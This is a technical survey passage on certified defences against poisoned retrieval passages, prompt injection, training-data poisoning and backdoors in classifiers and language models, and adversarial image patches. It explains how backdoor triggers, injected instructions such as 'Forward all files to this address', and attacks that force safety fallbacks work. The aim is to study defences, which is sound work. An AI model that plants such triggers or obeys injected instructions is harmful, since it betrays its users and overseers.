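Independent tests of RobustRAG do not clearly show this drawback. HotpotQA's questions were written to need more than one passage. In *PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 57% of them correctly when there was no attack, against 55% for the undefended system. With Vicuna-7B, RobustRAG scored 11 points below the undefended system on HotpotQA, but 19 points below it on Natural Questions, where one passage is usually enough. The models may have known some answers already, or one passage may often have been enough for HotpotQA too.

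### PRA-RAG and the position of an answer

PRA-RAG, the defence that Tan and colleagues presented in July 2026, combines the passages before the language model answers. It represents each passage as an embedding, a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, and measures the angle between embeddings. With eight passages, it works in four steps:

1. Form all 56 groups of three passages and join the three embeddings in each group into one long list.
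2. For each group, find the smallest angle within which more than half of all the groups lie.
3. Choose the group for which this angle is smallest.
4. Average the embeddings of its three passages, giving more weight to those closer to the question, and pass the result to the language model.

If one passage is malicious, 35 of the 56 groups are clean. The certificate measures the angle around the chosen group that includes 50 groups. At most 21 of those contain the malicious passage, so at least 29 are clean, a majority of all 56. Tan and colleagues prove that replacing one passage can move the chosen position by at most three times this angle.

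This guarantee bounds the embedding's position but does not certify the answer, because a small shift in an embedding can still change a generated word. The smoothed image features of Xia and colleagues have the same limitation. The bound also applies to the chosen group, whereas the model receives the weighted average.

The average bound on the shift ranges from 0.84 to 2.34 radians (48 to 134 degrees) across the models, datasets and attacks in the main results. Many of these bounds barely restrict the meaning, because two unrelated directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are typically about 90 degrees apart.

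The proof holds only if more than half of the groups are clean. With eight passages, two malicious ones break this condition, because only 20 of the 56 groups of three avoid both. Tan and colleagues also report bounds for 20 passages, four of which are malicious. Only 560 of the 1,140 groups are then clean, just under half, so the theorem does not apply.

Even a clean majority does not ensure that the chosen group is clean. The main text says the method needs no clear separation between clean and malicious embeddings, but the appendix assumes one to show that the method picks a clean group. An attacker could write a passage that resembles the genuine ones except for one false fact. Prompt injection is outside the defence's main aim.

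In tests with known attacks on Mistral-7B, with one malicious passage among eight, PRA-RAG gave the attacker's chosen answer in 1% to 3% of cases, depending on the dataset, compared with 9% to 24% for RobustRAG. However, RobustRAG gave more correct answers, with 66% against 62% on Natural Questions and 56% against 37% on HotpotQA. Tan and colleagues measured about 6 seconds per question for PRA-RAG and 26 to 27 for RobustRAG. *RAGSentinel* (2026), from the following month, also checks for geometric agreement among passages.

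### Guarantees by design

Much of the harm from prompt injection comes from a model's actions, such as sending a private file to a stranger. A system can rule out some of these actions without proving anything about the model's answers. Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) took this approach for language models that use tools such as email. Delattre and colleagues classify it as capability-based control, in which software outside the model restricts how each piece of data may be used.

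The core idea is to separate the user's instructions, which the system trusts, from everything else it reads. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send the notes of a meeting to Anna. The system plans the steps from this request alone: find the notes, look up Anna's address, and send the email. Even if the notes contain the sentence "Forward all files to this address", they cannot add a step to the plan, because the system treats them only as data. Before sending the email, it also checks where the address came from and whether a rule allows the notes to go there.

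Even if every document were malicious, this guarantee would still limit the system to permitted actions, whereas RobustRAG's proof fails once malicious passages outnumber useful ones. But if the notes give a false date for the next meeting, Anna still receives it, because sending the notes was permitted. The guarantee also depends on correct rules and on software that enforces them without errors.

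RobustRAG could protect the content of an answer while the outer system restricts the actions that follow. Neither proof would cover the whole result, because a permitted action based on a wrong answer can still do harm, and RobustRAG certifies answers for only some questions.

### The age of the certified models

Most of the certificates for text were obtained with models that are old or small by the standards of late 2026. RoBERTa and DistilBERT date from 2019. Llama 2 7B and Mistral-7B date from 2023 and have about seven billion weights each, and GPT-3.5 is from the same period. PRA-RAG includes newer models, the latest being GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025. GPT-5-mini does not accept embeddings as input, so the certified embeddings come from Llama 3 8B, which also converts the combined embedding back into text for GPT-5-mini.

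The proofs for erase-and-check and RobustRAG do not depend on a particular model, so they would also hold for a current one, but its certified accuracy would have to be measured. A stronger model would probably answer better from single passages, but the existing results give only weak support for expecting a large gain, since GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B both reached about 38% certified accuracy on RealtimeQA. A stronger model would also answer more questions correctly without retrieval, which would raise the score that RobustRAG has to beat.

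Some proofs are also hard to apply to current systems. Adding up next-word probabilities requires access to those probabilities at every step. Xiang and colleagues did not use that rule with GPT-3.5, because each token would have needed a separate request for every passage. RobustRAG's certificates assume that the model always gives the same output for the same input, while many services choose words partly at random. An agent that searches repeatedly fits the proof less well, because one malicious page can influence the next search and so all the passages that follow. All of these certificates take the trained model as given, so they do not cover a backdoor planted through its training data.

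## Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts a model through its training data, before anyone certifies it. Training sets often contain material from websites and users, so an attacker may be able to add examples that teach the model to make a mistake the attacker has chosen.

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) applies voting over parts to the training set. Each of its models learns from a small part of the data, so one poisoned example can corrupt only one vote.

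### One vote for each group of examples

The attacker may insert or remove up to $r$ training examples, with any content and any labels. Deep partition aggregation works in three steps:

1. Calculate a number from each training example by a fixed rule, divide it by $k$ and use the remainder as the example's group. For images, Levine and Feizi add up the pixel values.
2. Train a separate model on each of the $k$ groups.
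3. Let all $k$ models classify a new image, and return the label with the most votes.

The rule in step 1 may use only the example itself, not its position in the list, for the same reason that PointCert groups points by their coordinates. Training must also be repeatable, because otherwise an untouched group could produce a different model when training is repeated. Levine and Feizi therefore sort each group and fix the random choices in advance.

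Inserting or removing one example changes one group, and so at most one vote. Ignoring ties, the answer is therefore safe if $r$ is at most half the winning label's lead, as with Hammoudeh and Lowd's groups of pixels.

Suppose 250 models vote on a photograph, with 90 votes for "cat", 41 for "dog" and the rest scattered. The lead is 49, so $r$ can be as high as 24. After 24 poisoned examples, "cat" still wins by at least 66 votes to 65. Altering an existing example counts as a removal and an insertion, because the new version may land in a different group, so the same vote is safe against only 12 altered examples. With 250 models, $r$ cannot exceed 125 even if the vote is unanimous.

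A patch touches neighbouring parts of an image, but poisoned examples can each fall in a different group, so the proof must cover the case where they all do. As with a vote over bands, the certificate also holds for data that may already be poisoned, provided they are at most $r$ changes away from the clean data.

### How much poison CIFAR-10 models tolerate

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation*, compared this method with an improved version. The last three columns show certified accuracy on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images, for different numbers of inserted or removed images:

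| Method | Models | Clean accuracy | 10 changes | 20 changes | 50 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partition, $k=50$ | 50 | 70.2% | 46.4% | 19.4% | 0% |
| Finite aggregation, $k=50$ | 1,600 | 70.4% | 50.3% | 19.9% | 0% |
| Partition, $k=250$ | 250 | 55.8% | 44.3% | 34.0% | 13.6% |
| Finite aggregation, $k=250$ | 4,000 | 55.9% | 46.5% | 37.6% | 15.8% |

Ten images are 0.02% of the training set. More groups allow larger certificates but leave each model with less training data. With 250 groups, each model trains on about 200 images, or 20 per class, and Levine and Feizi found that a single model is right only 35% of the time. With 1,000 groups, a single model's accuracy falls to 23%, and the combined vote is right on 44.5% of clean images.

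Finite aggregation splits the data into $kd$ smaller groups and gives each group to $d$ models. Every model still trains on about $1/k$ of the data, but there are now $kd$ models. A poisoned example reaches $d$ of them, and the defender knows which ones. If $a$ of those models vote for the leader and $b$ already vote for the rival, the attack can cut the lead by at most

$$2a+(d-a-b)=d+a-b$$

votes, because the attacker gains nothing from models that vote for the rival anyway. With $d=16$, $a=8$ and $b=4$, that is 20 votes out of 4,000. Without this refinement, the proof would have to allow for 32. The certificate adds up the losses from the $r$ most damaging groups. Metzen and Yatsura's sharper test for patches uses the same fact about votes that the rival already has.

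The gain is at most 3.9 percentage points on CIFAR-10, and it requires training and running 16 or 32 times as many models. *Run-Off Election* (2023) improves the certificates of both methods by adding a run-off like Hammoudeh and Lowd's to the vote.

### The lethal dose conjecture

Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, proposed a limit on how many poisoned training examples any defence can tolerate. They conjectured that if even the most efficient learning method needs $n$ clean examples to classify a given input accurately, then no defence with a training set of $N$ examples can tolerate more than a constant multiple of $N/n$ poisoned ones.

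One argument for it starts with two possible worlds in which the same test image has different correct labels. Suppose the distributions of training examples in the two worlds differ by 1%, meaning that no event is more than one percentage point more likely in one world than in the other. For the probability of a learner's answer to differ by one half between the worlds, the learner needs at least 0.5/0.01 = 50 clean examples. But an attacker who changes about 1% of the training set can make data from one world look exactly like data from the other, and then no learner can tell them apart. As the worlds become more alike, the learner needs more clean examples and the attacker needs to change a smaller share of the training set.

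Wang and colleagues proved the conjecture for three idealised tasks. In the easiest, a perfect feature extractor has sorted the inputs into one cluster per class, and the learner only has to match clusters to labels. With 10 classes, this takes on the order of 10 clean examples, and poisoning on the order of a tenth of the data defeats any defence. The limit remains a conjecture for real images and neural networks.

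If it is true, deep partition aggregation is already as good as any defence up to a constant factor, provided its base models learn as efficiently as possible. Splitting $N$ training examples into groups of $n$ gives $N/n$ votes, and a clear majority holds even if a fixed share of them is corrupted. This suggests improving the learner instead of the vote, although a constant factor can still matter a great deal in practice. Wang and colleagues improved the learner by training on more varied alterations of each image. On CIFAR-10, the base models then needed only half as many images for the same accuracy, so the defence could use twice as many groups and tolerate about twice as much poison at a similar certified accuracy. On German traffic signs, it tolerated more than three times as much.

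Levine and Feizi's defence against false labels shows a larger effect. The defence assumes that the attacker can change labels but not images, so every model can safely learn general features from all 50,000 images and use only its own group's labels. With 1,000 groups of 50 labels, a single model was right 76% of the time instead of 23%. The vote reached a clean accuracy of 89.0%, and at least half the test images had a certificate against 392 changed labels.

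The conjecture concerns an attacker with one chosen target. *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?* (2023) argues that the conjecture may overestimate how much an attacker can reduce overall accuracy, because different test inputs may require different poison. In the finite aggregation experiments with 50 plain groups, 67.9% of test images were individually certified against a single change, while the worst single change would have left 68.8% correct. The gap could be wider for larger attacks.

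### Language models

Pretraining a separate language model on each group of data would be wasteful. With 500 groups, each model would learn from 1/500 of the text, and answering any question would require running all 500 models. Instead, partitioning is feasible during fine-tuning, where an already capable model learns a task from few examples.

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* did this for a model that chooses which software tool to call. It split 50,000 examples into 500 groups of 100 and fine-tuned a copy of OLMo-2, a model with one billion weights, on each group. The copies' vote chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. For the median request, an attacker would have to insert or remove at least 249 examples, 0.5% of the data, to get a different valid tool call.

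The median certificate is almost the maximum for 500 votes, so the models were nearly unanimous on at least half the requests. They probably agree so often because they all start from the same pretrained model. They also share its mistakes and any poison in its pretraining data, which the certificate does not cover. Running the 500 models one after another took 150 seconds per response on one GPU, compared with 0.3 seconds for a single model. Fine-tuning only the last three layers made this about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median certificate fell to 163 examples.

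Longer answers are harder to certify. Each token depends on the ones before it, so a certificate for the tenth token doesn't hold if the attacker can change the second. The models therefore vote on one token at a time, and the whole answer is guaranteed only against as many poisoned examples as its least robust token can withstand. In a test with 20 groups of preference data, which teach a model which of two answers people prefer, plain voting guaranteed an average of about six tokens against one poisoned example and half a token or less against nine.

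A defender can certify against only certain harmful continuations, which gives a weaker guarantee that lasts longer. Suppose 11 of 20 models begin an answer with "Sorry", nine with "I" and none with "Sure". Depending on the rule for ties, an attacker needs one or two poisoned examples to replace "Sorry" with "I", but seven or eight to make "Sure" win, because it must take votes from both "Sorry" and "I". In the same test, the weaker guarantee kept the attacker from completing a given harmful answer for an average of 20 to 25 tokens with one poisoned example, and for 8 to 9 tokens with nine.

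### Backdoors

A backdoor attack combines poisoned training data with a change to the input. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a small sticker, to some training images and labels them "speed limit". The model learns to associate the trigger with that label. It behaves normally when the sticker is absent, but classifies a stop sign with the sticker on it as a speed limit sign.

Deep partition aggregation gives partial protection. Its certificate holds for any input, including one with a trigger, but it guarantees only the answer that the models would have given to that input after clean training. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) notes that this stops a backdoor only if the trigger would fail without poisoned data. A plain yellow square would probably fail, but an attacker could instead use an adversarial patch, which might fool the models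 even after clean training.

Zhang, Albarghouthi and D'Antoni (2023), in *PECAN*, closed this gap by combining two certificates. They train one model on each group, then check whether each model's answer withstands every allowed change to the input. Models that fail the check abstain. Let $N_1$ models have a certified answer for the leading label and $N_2$ for the runner-up, while $N_3$ abstain. The proof assumes that a trigger can turn every abstention into a vote for the runner-up, so the system tolerates

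$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{N_1-N_2-N_3}{2}\right\rfloor$$

poisoned examples, again ignoring ties. With 170, 20 and 60 models, $r$ is 45. Against BadNets, a published attack that uses patches as triggers, PECAN cut the average success rate from 90.2% to 0.7%.

PECAN accepts any certificate for the individual models as long as it is exact rather than probabilistic, so PatchCleanser's masks would work. The computation would be heavy, because each image would need 166,500 model runs (250 models on 666 masked copies). Each model would also have to recognise partly hidden objects after training on only 1/250 of the data.

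### What TextGuard certifies

A text backdoor may use a harmless word as its trigger, such as "actually" in "the film is actually full of charm". Attackers often poison a substantial share of the examples, too many for a defence that votes over groups of examples. SST-2 has 6,920 training sentences. If 10% of them carry a trigger, tolerating all 692 would take at least 1,384 groups of about five sentences each.

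*TextGuard* (Pei, Jia and colleagues, 2023) divides the words instead, using a hash function to assign each word in the vocabulary to one of $m$ groups. Model $j$ receives only the words of group $j$ from each text, both in training and when it classifies new texts. A trigger word such as "actually" always falls into the same group, so it can corrupt only one model even if it appears in thousands of training texts. A trigger of $t$ words corrupts at most $t$ models, so the answer is safe if the leading label is more than $2t$ votes ahead. TextGuard also puts the words in each group in a fixed order, which defeats triggers that rely on word order or sentence structure.

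The certificate therefore limits the number of different trigger words but not the number of texts that contain them. Pei and colleagues used three, five or seven groups, which can protect against at most one, two or three trigger words respectively. SST-2 sentences have 19 words on average, so with seven groups each model receives an average of fewer than three words per sentence. All test texts share the same trigger, which allows a collective certificate. For two trigger words and seven groups, they checked all 21 pairs of groups and reported the accuracy under the worst pair.

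The proof has a gap when the attacker also changes labels. A false label affects every group, because each fragment of a text inherits that text's label. Pei and colleagues therefore compare the backdoored system with one trained on the same share of false labels but without triggers. In their experiments they choose the relabelled texts at random, whereas a real attacker could choose the most damaging ones. The guarantee has fewer caveats for attacks that add the trigger only to texts that already have the target label.

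Hammoudeh and Lowd's groups of pixels, like TextGuard's groups of words, limit how many models a trigger can reach. However, Zhang and colleagues point out that Hammoudeh and Lowd's defence cannot handle triggers that change position from image to image.

### A patch certificate on a backdoored model

The proofs for PatchCleanser and for voting over bands do not depend on how the base model was trained. If a backdoored model labels all 666 masked copies of a clean stop-sign photograph "stop", then no patch within the threat model can change the answer, even if that patch is the backdoor's trigger. A backdoored model usually behaves normally on such copies, because they contain no trigger.

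Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list patch defences among those that cannot stop backdoors. Their definition asks for more, since the poisoned system must give the answer that a system trained on clean data would have given. When the training set is fixed, their definition reduces to the ordinary certificate. The patch certificate therefore helps on the following conditions:

- The whole trigger fits inside the assumed patch.
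- The defender computes the certificate on the poisoned model itself. A certified accuracy measured on a cleanly trained copy does not carry over.
- The images used to measure certified accuracy are clean and correctly labelled, so they must not come from the poisoned data.

Poisoning can still reduce the number of certificates. An attacker who knows the defence could poison the data so that the model misclassifies any image containing one of the defence's grey masks. Low certified accuracy on clean labelled images would reveal this, unless the attacker made the behaviour depend on a second signal that those images lack. *Certifiers Make Neural Networks Vulnerable to Availability Attacks* (2021) demonstrates a related attack on certificates against small changes, in which a trigger makes certification fail. In one test on handwritten digits, pruning the least active 75% of neurons in one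 layer restored certified robustness on triggered images to only 38.0%. If a system hands over to a person or a backup whenever a certificate is missing, an attacker could use the trigger to force a handover at any time.

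## How to judge a certificate before relying on it

Suppliers of certified defences usually quote a single figure, the certified accuracy. Before relying on it, a reviewer needs to know which inputs the figure describes, what the system does under attack, which attacks the proof covers, whether the running code meets the proof's assumptions, and how closely the test images resemble those the system will process. Checking in this order is best because the other questions don't matter if the certificate cannot apply to the input.

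### Clean images and received images

Certified accuracy is measured on unaltered images. A car or a border checkpoint receives images that may already carry a patch, and PatchCleanser's condition, which requires the true label, is of little use there. In *MRCert*, Zhou and colleagues restate the condition so that a user can check it without the true label. The base model must give every copy of the image under one or two masks the same label as the whole image.

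Suppose a clean image passes the check, and a patch then changes the model's label for the whole image from "stop" to "speed limit". One of the masks hides the patch, so the copy under that mask is the same as before the attack and the model still labels it "stop". This no longer matches the label of the whole image, so the patched image fails the check. PatchCleanser may still return "stop", but the user cannot tell that a proof guarantees this answer. Designing the defence to handle more patches does not help, because the copy that hides the patch will always get a different label from the whole image.

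MRCert avoids this by treating images differently according to how many patches they seem to carry:

1. If the label of the whole image survives every pair of masks, return it.
2. Otherwise, look for one mask whose label survives any two further masks, and return that label.
3. Otherwise, look for a pair of masks whose label survives any two further masks, and return that label.
4. If nothing passes, return the label of the whole image.

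An answer from step 1 gets a certificate if it stays the same under every set of three masks. An answer from step 2 gets one if the label under some single mask stays the same whenever three more masks are added. Answers from steps 3 and 4 never get one.

These numbers follow from what each certificate has to cover. If an image passes with three masks and an attacker then adds a patch, one mask hides the patch and any two other masks leave the label unchanged, so step 2 can find the right answer. No wrong label can pass step 2, because one of the two further masks might hide the patch. If the received image already carries a patch, some of the images one patch away from it have two patches. One mask has to hide the old patch and another the new one, and step 3 adds two more masks.

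Zhou and colleagues attacked 500 ImageNet images with a 16-by-16-pixel patch, using 80 random starts per image and 150 steps per start. The attack had full access to the base model but did not take the recovery rule into account. The base model labelled 14.6% of the patched images correctly. Of the about 427 it got wrong, MRCert returned the right label with a certificate for 35.1%, or about 150 images. PatchCURE, which relies on PatchCleanser's condition, certified none. With 32-pixel patches, the base model was wrong every time, and MRCert certified 24.8%.

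MRCert provides the extra information but recovers fewer correct labels than PatchCURE. With a 16-pixel patch, it recovered the right label for 62.4% of all images, against 67.6% for PatchCURE, and with 32-pixel patches the gap grew to 13 points. MRCert also certifies fewer clean images, 57.8% against 63.5% for the smaller patch and 39.5% against 53.4% for the larger. MRCert's 35.1% was measured against one attack, so another attack could lower it. The corresponding proven result is that for 38.7% of all clean images, every version with one 16-pixel patch would get a certificate.

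If the model misreads the clean sign, a certificate on the received image can certify the same wrong prediction, so clean accuracy matters here too. In the same comparison, clean accuracy was 81.3% for MRCert and 71.4% for the voting defence.

### An answer or an alert

"Protected" can mean that the system still gives the right answer or only that it raises an alert. *CrossCert*, also by Zhou and colleagues, shows how much the share of certified images can depend on which is meant. Its defence runs PatchCleanser and a vote over bands side by side, returns PatchCleanser's label, and raises an alert if the two disagree or if no label passes PatchCleanser's test. On ImageNet with a 2% patch, 63.2% of images had a detection certificate and 57.8% a recovery certificate. Only 39.5% were certified to get the right label with no alert under every allowed patch, which Zhou and colleagues call unwavering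 certification. For the other images with a detection certificate, an attacker may be able to force an alert.

A detection certificate does not require the clean image to pass without an alert, so a system that raises an alert on every image would meet the definition. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2025) presents HiCert, a defence that can come close to doing this. HiCert raises an alert if any masked copy of the image gets a different label from the whole image, or if any copy with the same label has a confidence below a threshold $\tau$. It certifies an image if every masked copy with a wrong label has a confidence below $\tau$.

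The proof uses the masked copy of the image in which the mask hides the patch. If the model labels this copy correctly, a wrong label for the whole image differs from the copy's label and triggers the alert. If the model labels the copy wrongly, that label either differs from the whole image's label or matches it with low confidence, and both cases trigger the alert. HiCert can therefore certify images that the base model mislabels under some masks, which earlier detection defences could not do.

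These are the results on ImageNet with a 32-pixel patch. The base model labels 82.5% of clean images correctly, and the last column shows how many of them get through without an alert:

| Threshold $\tau$ | Certified accuracy | False alerts, as a share of correctly labelled clean images | Clean images labelled correctly with no alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (agreement only) | 69.3% | 16.0% | 69.3% |
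| 0.5 | 77.9% | 25.6% | 61.4% |
| 0.8 | 82.0% | 48.6% | 42.4% |
| 0.9 | 82.4% | 83.4% | 13.7% |

Zhou and colleagues report a clean accuracy of 82.5% in every row because that figure leaves out false alerts, which they report separately. At $\tau=0.8$, the model is right on 97.5% of the images that pass without an alert, compared with 91.3% for agreement only. For some uses, perhaps at a checkpoint that can send half its images to staff, that gain is worth the extra false alerts.

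In their 2023 survey, Xiang and colleagues found that three other detection papers, on PatchVeto, ViP and the segmentation defence by Yatsura and colleagues, did not count false alerts on clean images as errors. Counting them lowers clean accuracy to the level of certified accuracy. For ViP on ImageNet, it falls from 83.7% to 74.6%. The names of the measures also need checking. According to Zhou and colleagues, the main tables in the published version of PatchCensor, as PatchVeto was later called, use the same name for different measures.

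Papers also differ in what the alert has to catch. ViP and PatchCensor guarantee an alert when a patch changes the label, while HiCert guarantees one whenever the label under attack is wrong. The difference matters for signs that the model mislabels even without a patch. Suppose the model labels a cliff warning as the end of a speed limit, but its labels for the masked copies differ, so the system raises an alert. An attacker could add a patch that keeps the wrong label and silences the alert. The ViP and PatchCensor guarantees do not cover this attack because the label has not changed.

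A detection certificate is no more useful than its fallback at full load, because an attacker may also want to trigger alerts. In *Availability Attacks Against Neural Network Certifiers Based on Backdoors*, Lorenz, Kwiatkowska and Fritz (2021) poisoned 1% of the training data to create triggers that cut the share of certified predictions by up to 95 percentage points, leaving the rest to a fallback such as a person. An attacker using patches may not need to poison anything. If 10,000 images arrive an hour and 16% raise false alerts, the operator needs staff for 1,600 checks an hour. Someone who can put a patch in front of the camera could raise that to 10,000, and the staff would then have to check less carefully or let a queue build up.

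### Patch size, distance and number

The proof covers a patch of a fixed size in pixels, but an attacker's physical sticker fills more pixels as the camera approaches. Halving the distance quadruples the share of the image it covers, so a sticker that covers 0.5% of the frame at 20 metres covers 2% at 10 metres and 8% at 5. A certificate for a 2% patch would then not apply in the last 10 metres, where the car has the least time to react.

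If the classifier receives a crop of the sign instead of the whole frame, the sticker covers about the same share of the image at any distance. On a square sign 75 centimetres wide, a square sticker covering 2% of the area is 10.6 centimetres wide. But another model usually makes the crop, and the sticker may influence where it cuts. A reviewer should therefore ask which image the percentage refers to and what produces that image.

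A figure for one patch size also doesn't show how quickly protection falls as the patch grows. In *CrossCert*, unwavering certification on ImageNet dropped from 44.7% to 39.5% and then 35.5% as the patch grew from 1% to 2% and 3% of the image. A second patch is easier to handle in detection than in recovery, because detection needs only two masks at a time instead of four. When Zhou and colleagues tested HiCert against two patches and against rectangular ones, certified accuracy changed by no more than 2 points, though false alerts increased. It is therefore reasonable to expect suppliers of detection systems to test more than a single square patch.

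The threat model also requires that nothing changes outside the patch, which may not hold for images from real cameras. Resizing an image blends each pixel with its neighbours, and JPEG compression works on blocks of pixels, so both can let the patch alter pixels just outside its edge. A defender can allow for this by assuming a slightly larger patch. Automatic exposure is a worse problem, because a very bright sticker can make the camera darken the whole picture.

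### Probabilities, rounding and bugs

When a guarantee is probabilistic, as with randomised smoothing, more inputs mean more false certificates. With 99.9% confidence per input, a system that processes a million images a day could issue up to about 1,000 false certificates a day. An attacker would have to attack one of those images to benefit, but a supplier should still state how many false certificates to expect across the expected traffic, not the chance of one for a single image.

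Some guarantees depend on a quantity that the defence only estimates, such as the limit Zhang and colleagues use for how fast a network's scores can change. If the estimate is too low for an input, the guarantee does not hold for that input, and the system gives no warning. CertVLA calls for the same caution because its guarantee of a completed task depends on an assumption about the robot's behaviour.

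Even an exact theorem describes an ideal program, which the actual code may not match. *Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of differential privacy, which adds noise to statistics so that they reveal little about any one person. Its mathematics assumed exact numbers, but computers round them, and researchers later developed attacks that exploit the rounding. The paper recommends shared, open code with checked proofs, as the OpenDP project provides for privacy. Research on errors in certification code is scarce. Zhou and colleagues tested their HiCert code and fixed the bugs they found, but say others may remain.

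Patch proofs need very little arithmetic and mainly require the model to give identical masked copies the same label. This can fail on a graphics processor, because the order in which it adds numbers can depend on how many images it processes together, and each order rounds differently. If two labels have almost equal scores, the same copy could get "stop" during certification and "yield" in use. Fixing the order of the calculations removes the problem. Alternatively, the certification code could reject any copy whose top two scores are nearly equal.

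A reviewer can check the masks against every possible patch position. For a 32-pixel patch in a 224-pixel image and 36 masks, this takes about 1.3 million comparisons, which a laptop can do in seconds, and it would catch a mask that is one pixel too narrow. The reviewer can also put random patches on certified images and see whether the promised property ever fails. One failure proves that something is wrong, but this test cannot prove that the code is right. The reviewer also has to compare the theorem with the rule that the program follows. CertMask's theorems, for example, never covered the rule that picks its label.

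### From a test set to a deployed system

Lorenz and colleagues distinguish between using a certifier before deployment, to measure what share of a test set it can certify, and using it during operation, to check each input. The test-set share predicts the share in operation only if the inputs come from the same distribution, and an attacker has an incentive to supply inputs that don't. Checking each input avoids this problem, but the system then needs a fallback for every input that fails. For patches, it also needs a certificate that works on received images, which may already contain a patch.

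High clean accuracy on new data does not guarantee high certified accuracy. In the HiCert experiments by Zhou and colleagues, a ResNet classified 80.4% of ImageNet photographs correctly, and the plain agreement check certified 61.1% against a 16-pixel patch. On German traffic signs, the ResNet classified 97.9% correctly, but the same check certified only 42.8%. Cullen and colleagues argue more generally that the standard test sets are too uniform to stand in for other data, and that a dataset's geographic and cultural biases affect how well results carry over.

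Certified accuracy is also an average, but an attacker can choose which input to attack. Suppose each sign has a 62% chance of having a certificate, independently of the others, and an attacker can pick from ten signs. The chance that at least one has no certificate is $1-0.62^{10}$, or 99.2%.

An image without a certificate is often vulnerable to attack, though not always. Zhou and colleagues used 32-pixel patches to attack the images that the agreement check could not certify. For almost every such image on ImageNet, they found a patch that made all the copies agree on a wrong label. On German traffic signs, they succeeded with more than a quarter. The ImageNet certificates therefore separate safe images from vulnerable ones quite accurately, and a reviewer should treat the uncertified images as vulnerable.

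### Whether certificates give security

Cullen and colleagues argue that certificates, as researchers now present them, may provide more "security theater" than security. The strongest form of their argument assumes that every proof is correct. A certificate measures how far an input is from a change of label, not whether the label is right, so a model that labelled every image "stop" would earn a certificate for each one. An attacker who exceeds the assumed limit can therefore produce a misclassified image that is still certified, as DorPatch did against PatchCleanser with scattered stickers. The operator does not know the true label and sees the same certificate whether or not the image was manipulated.

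An operator who believes a model is safe because it is certified may drop other safeguards, such as inspections or a second sensor, and end up less secure than with a model that nobody trusted. Certificates can also help attackers narrow their search by showing where an attack cannot succeed. Cullen and colleagues want operators to show certificates only to people with trusted access to the model.

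Cullen and colleagues consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and answer that false confidence will probably outweigh the gain. They offer no measurements to support this prediction about how people behave.

Researchers developed certificates to end a cycle in which each new attack broke the latest defence, as happened to Local Gradient Smoothing and other early patch defences. Lorenz and colleagues, who attack certified systems, agree that nobody can break the guarantee of a sound certifier. Their attack removes certificates but does not make any of them false. A new attack cannot make a certified accuracy of 62% collapse, as long as the attacker keeps to the threat model and the inputs resemble the test set.

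If a received image has a voting certificate or one from MRCert, and the attacker had only one patch of the assumed size, then no patch changed the answer. Cullen and colleagues accept the corresponding point for small changes, agreeing that the label stays the same if the attacker is known to keep within the certified limit. The dispute is therefore about whether anyone can enforce the limit. At a staffed passport gate with a camera at a fixed distance, an operator can refuse a traveller with three stickers on their face. On a public road, nobody can stop an attacker from using a larger sticker or a second one. The same proof can therefore give much less security on the road than at the gate, so a claim of security has to describe the place as well as the model.

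### One product claim, checked

Suppose a company advertises a sign reader for driverless cars with the words "91% of traffic signs provably protected against adversarial stickers, 97% accuracy", and that its data sheet gives the details in the table.

| Check | Data sheet | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Input | The company computed the certificates on clean, labelled photographs | The car cannot tell whether the sign in front of it has one |
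| Result under attack | An alert; 45% of correctly read clean signs also raise one | Only 53% of clean signs get a correct reading with no alert |
| Threat model | One square sticker covering 2% of the cropped sign | On a 75-centimetre sign, an 11-centimetre sticker is too large, and so are two small ones |
| Type of guarantee | Exact, with masks applied after the camera resizes the image | The masks need a margin for blended pixels, and someone has to test the code |
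| Test set | 500 German signs in daylight | Sampling error alone gives a range of about 88% to 93%, and night or another country may lie outside it |

An accurate version of the advertisement would state that, on 500 clean daylight photographs of German signs, the system read 53% correctly without an alert. It would also state that, for 91% of the photographs, no single square sticker covering up to 2% of the cropped sign can cause a wrong reading without an alert, provided that the code is correct and the rest of the image stays the same.

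Such a system could be useful to a mapping company that sends doubtful signs to its staff. A driverless car can't do that, so it would have no usable reading for more than four in ten signs, even without an attack.
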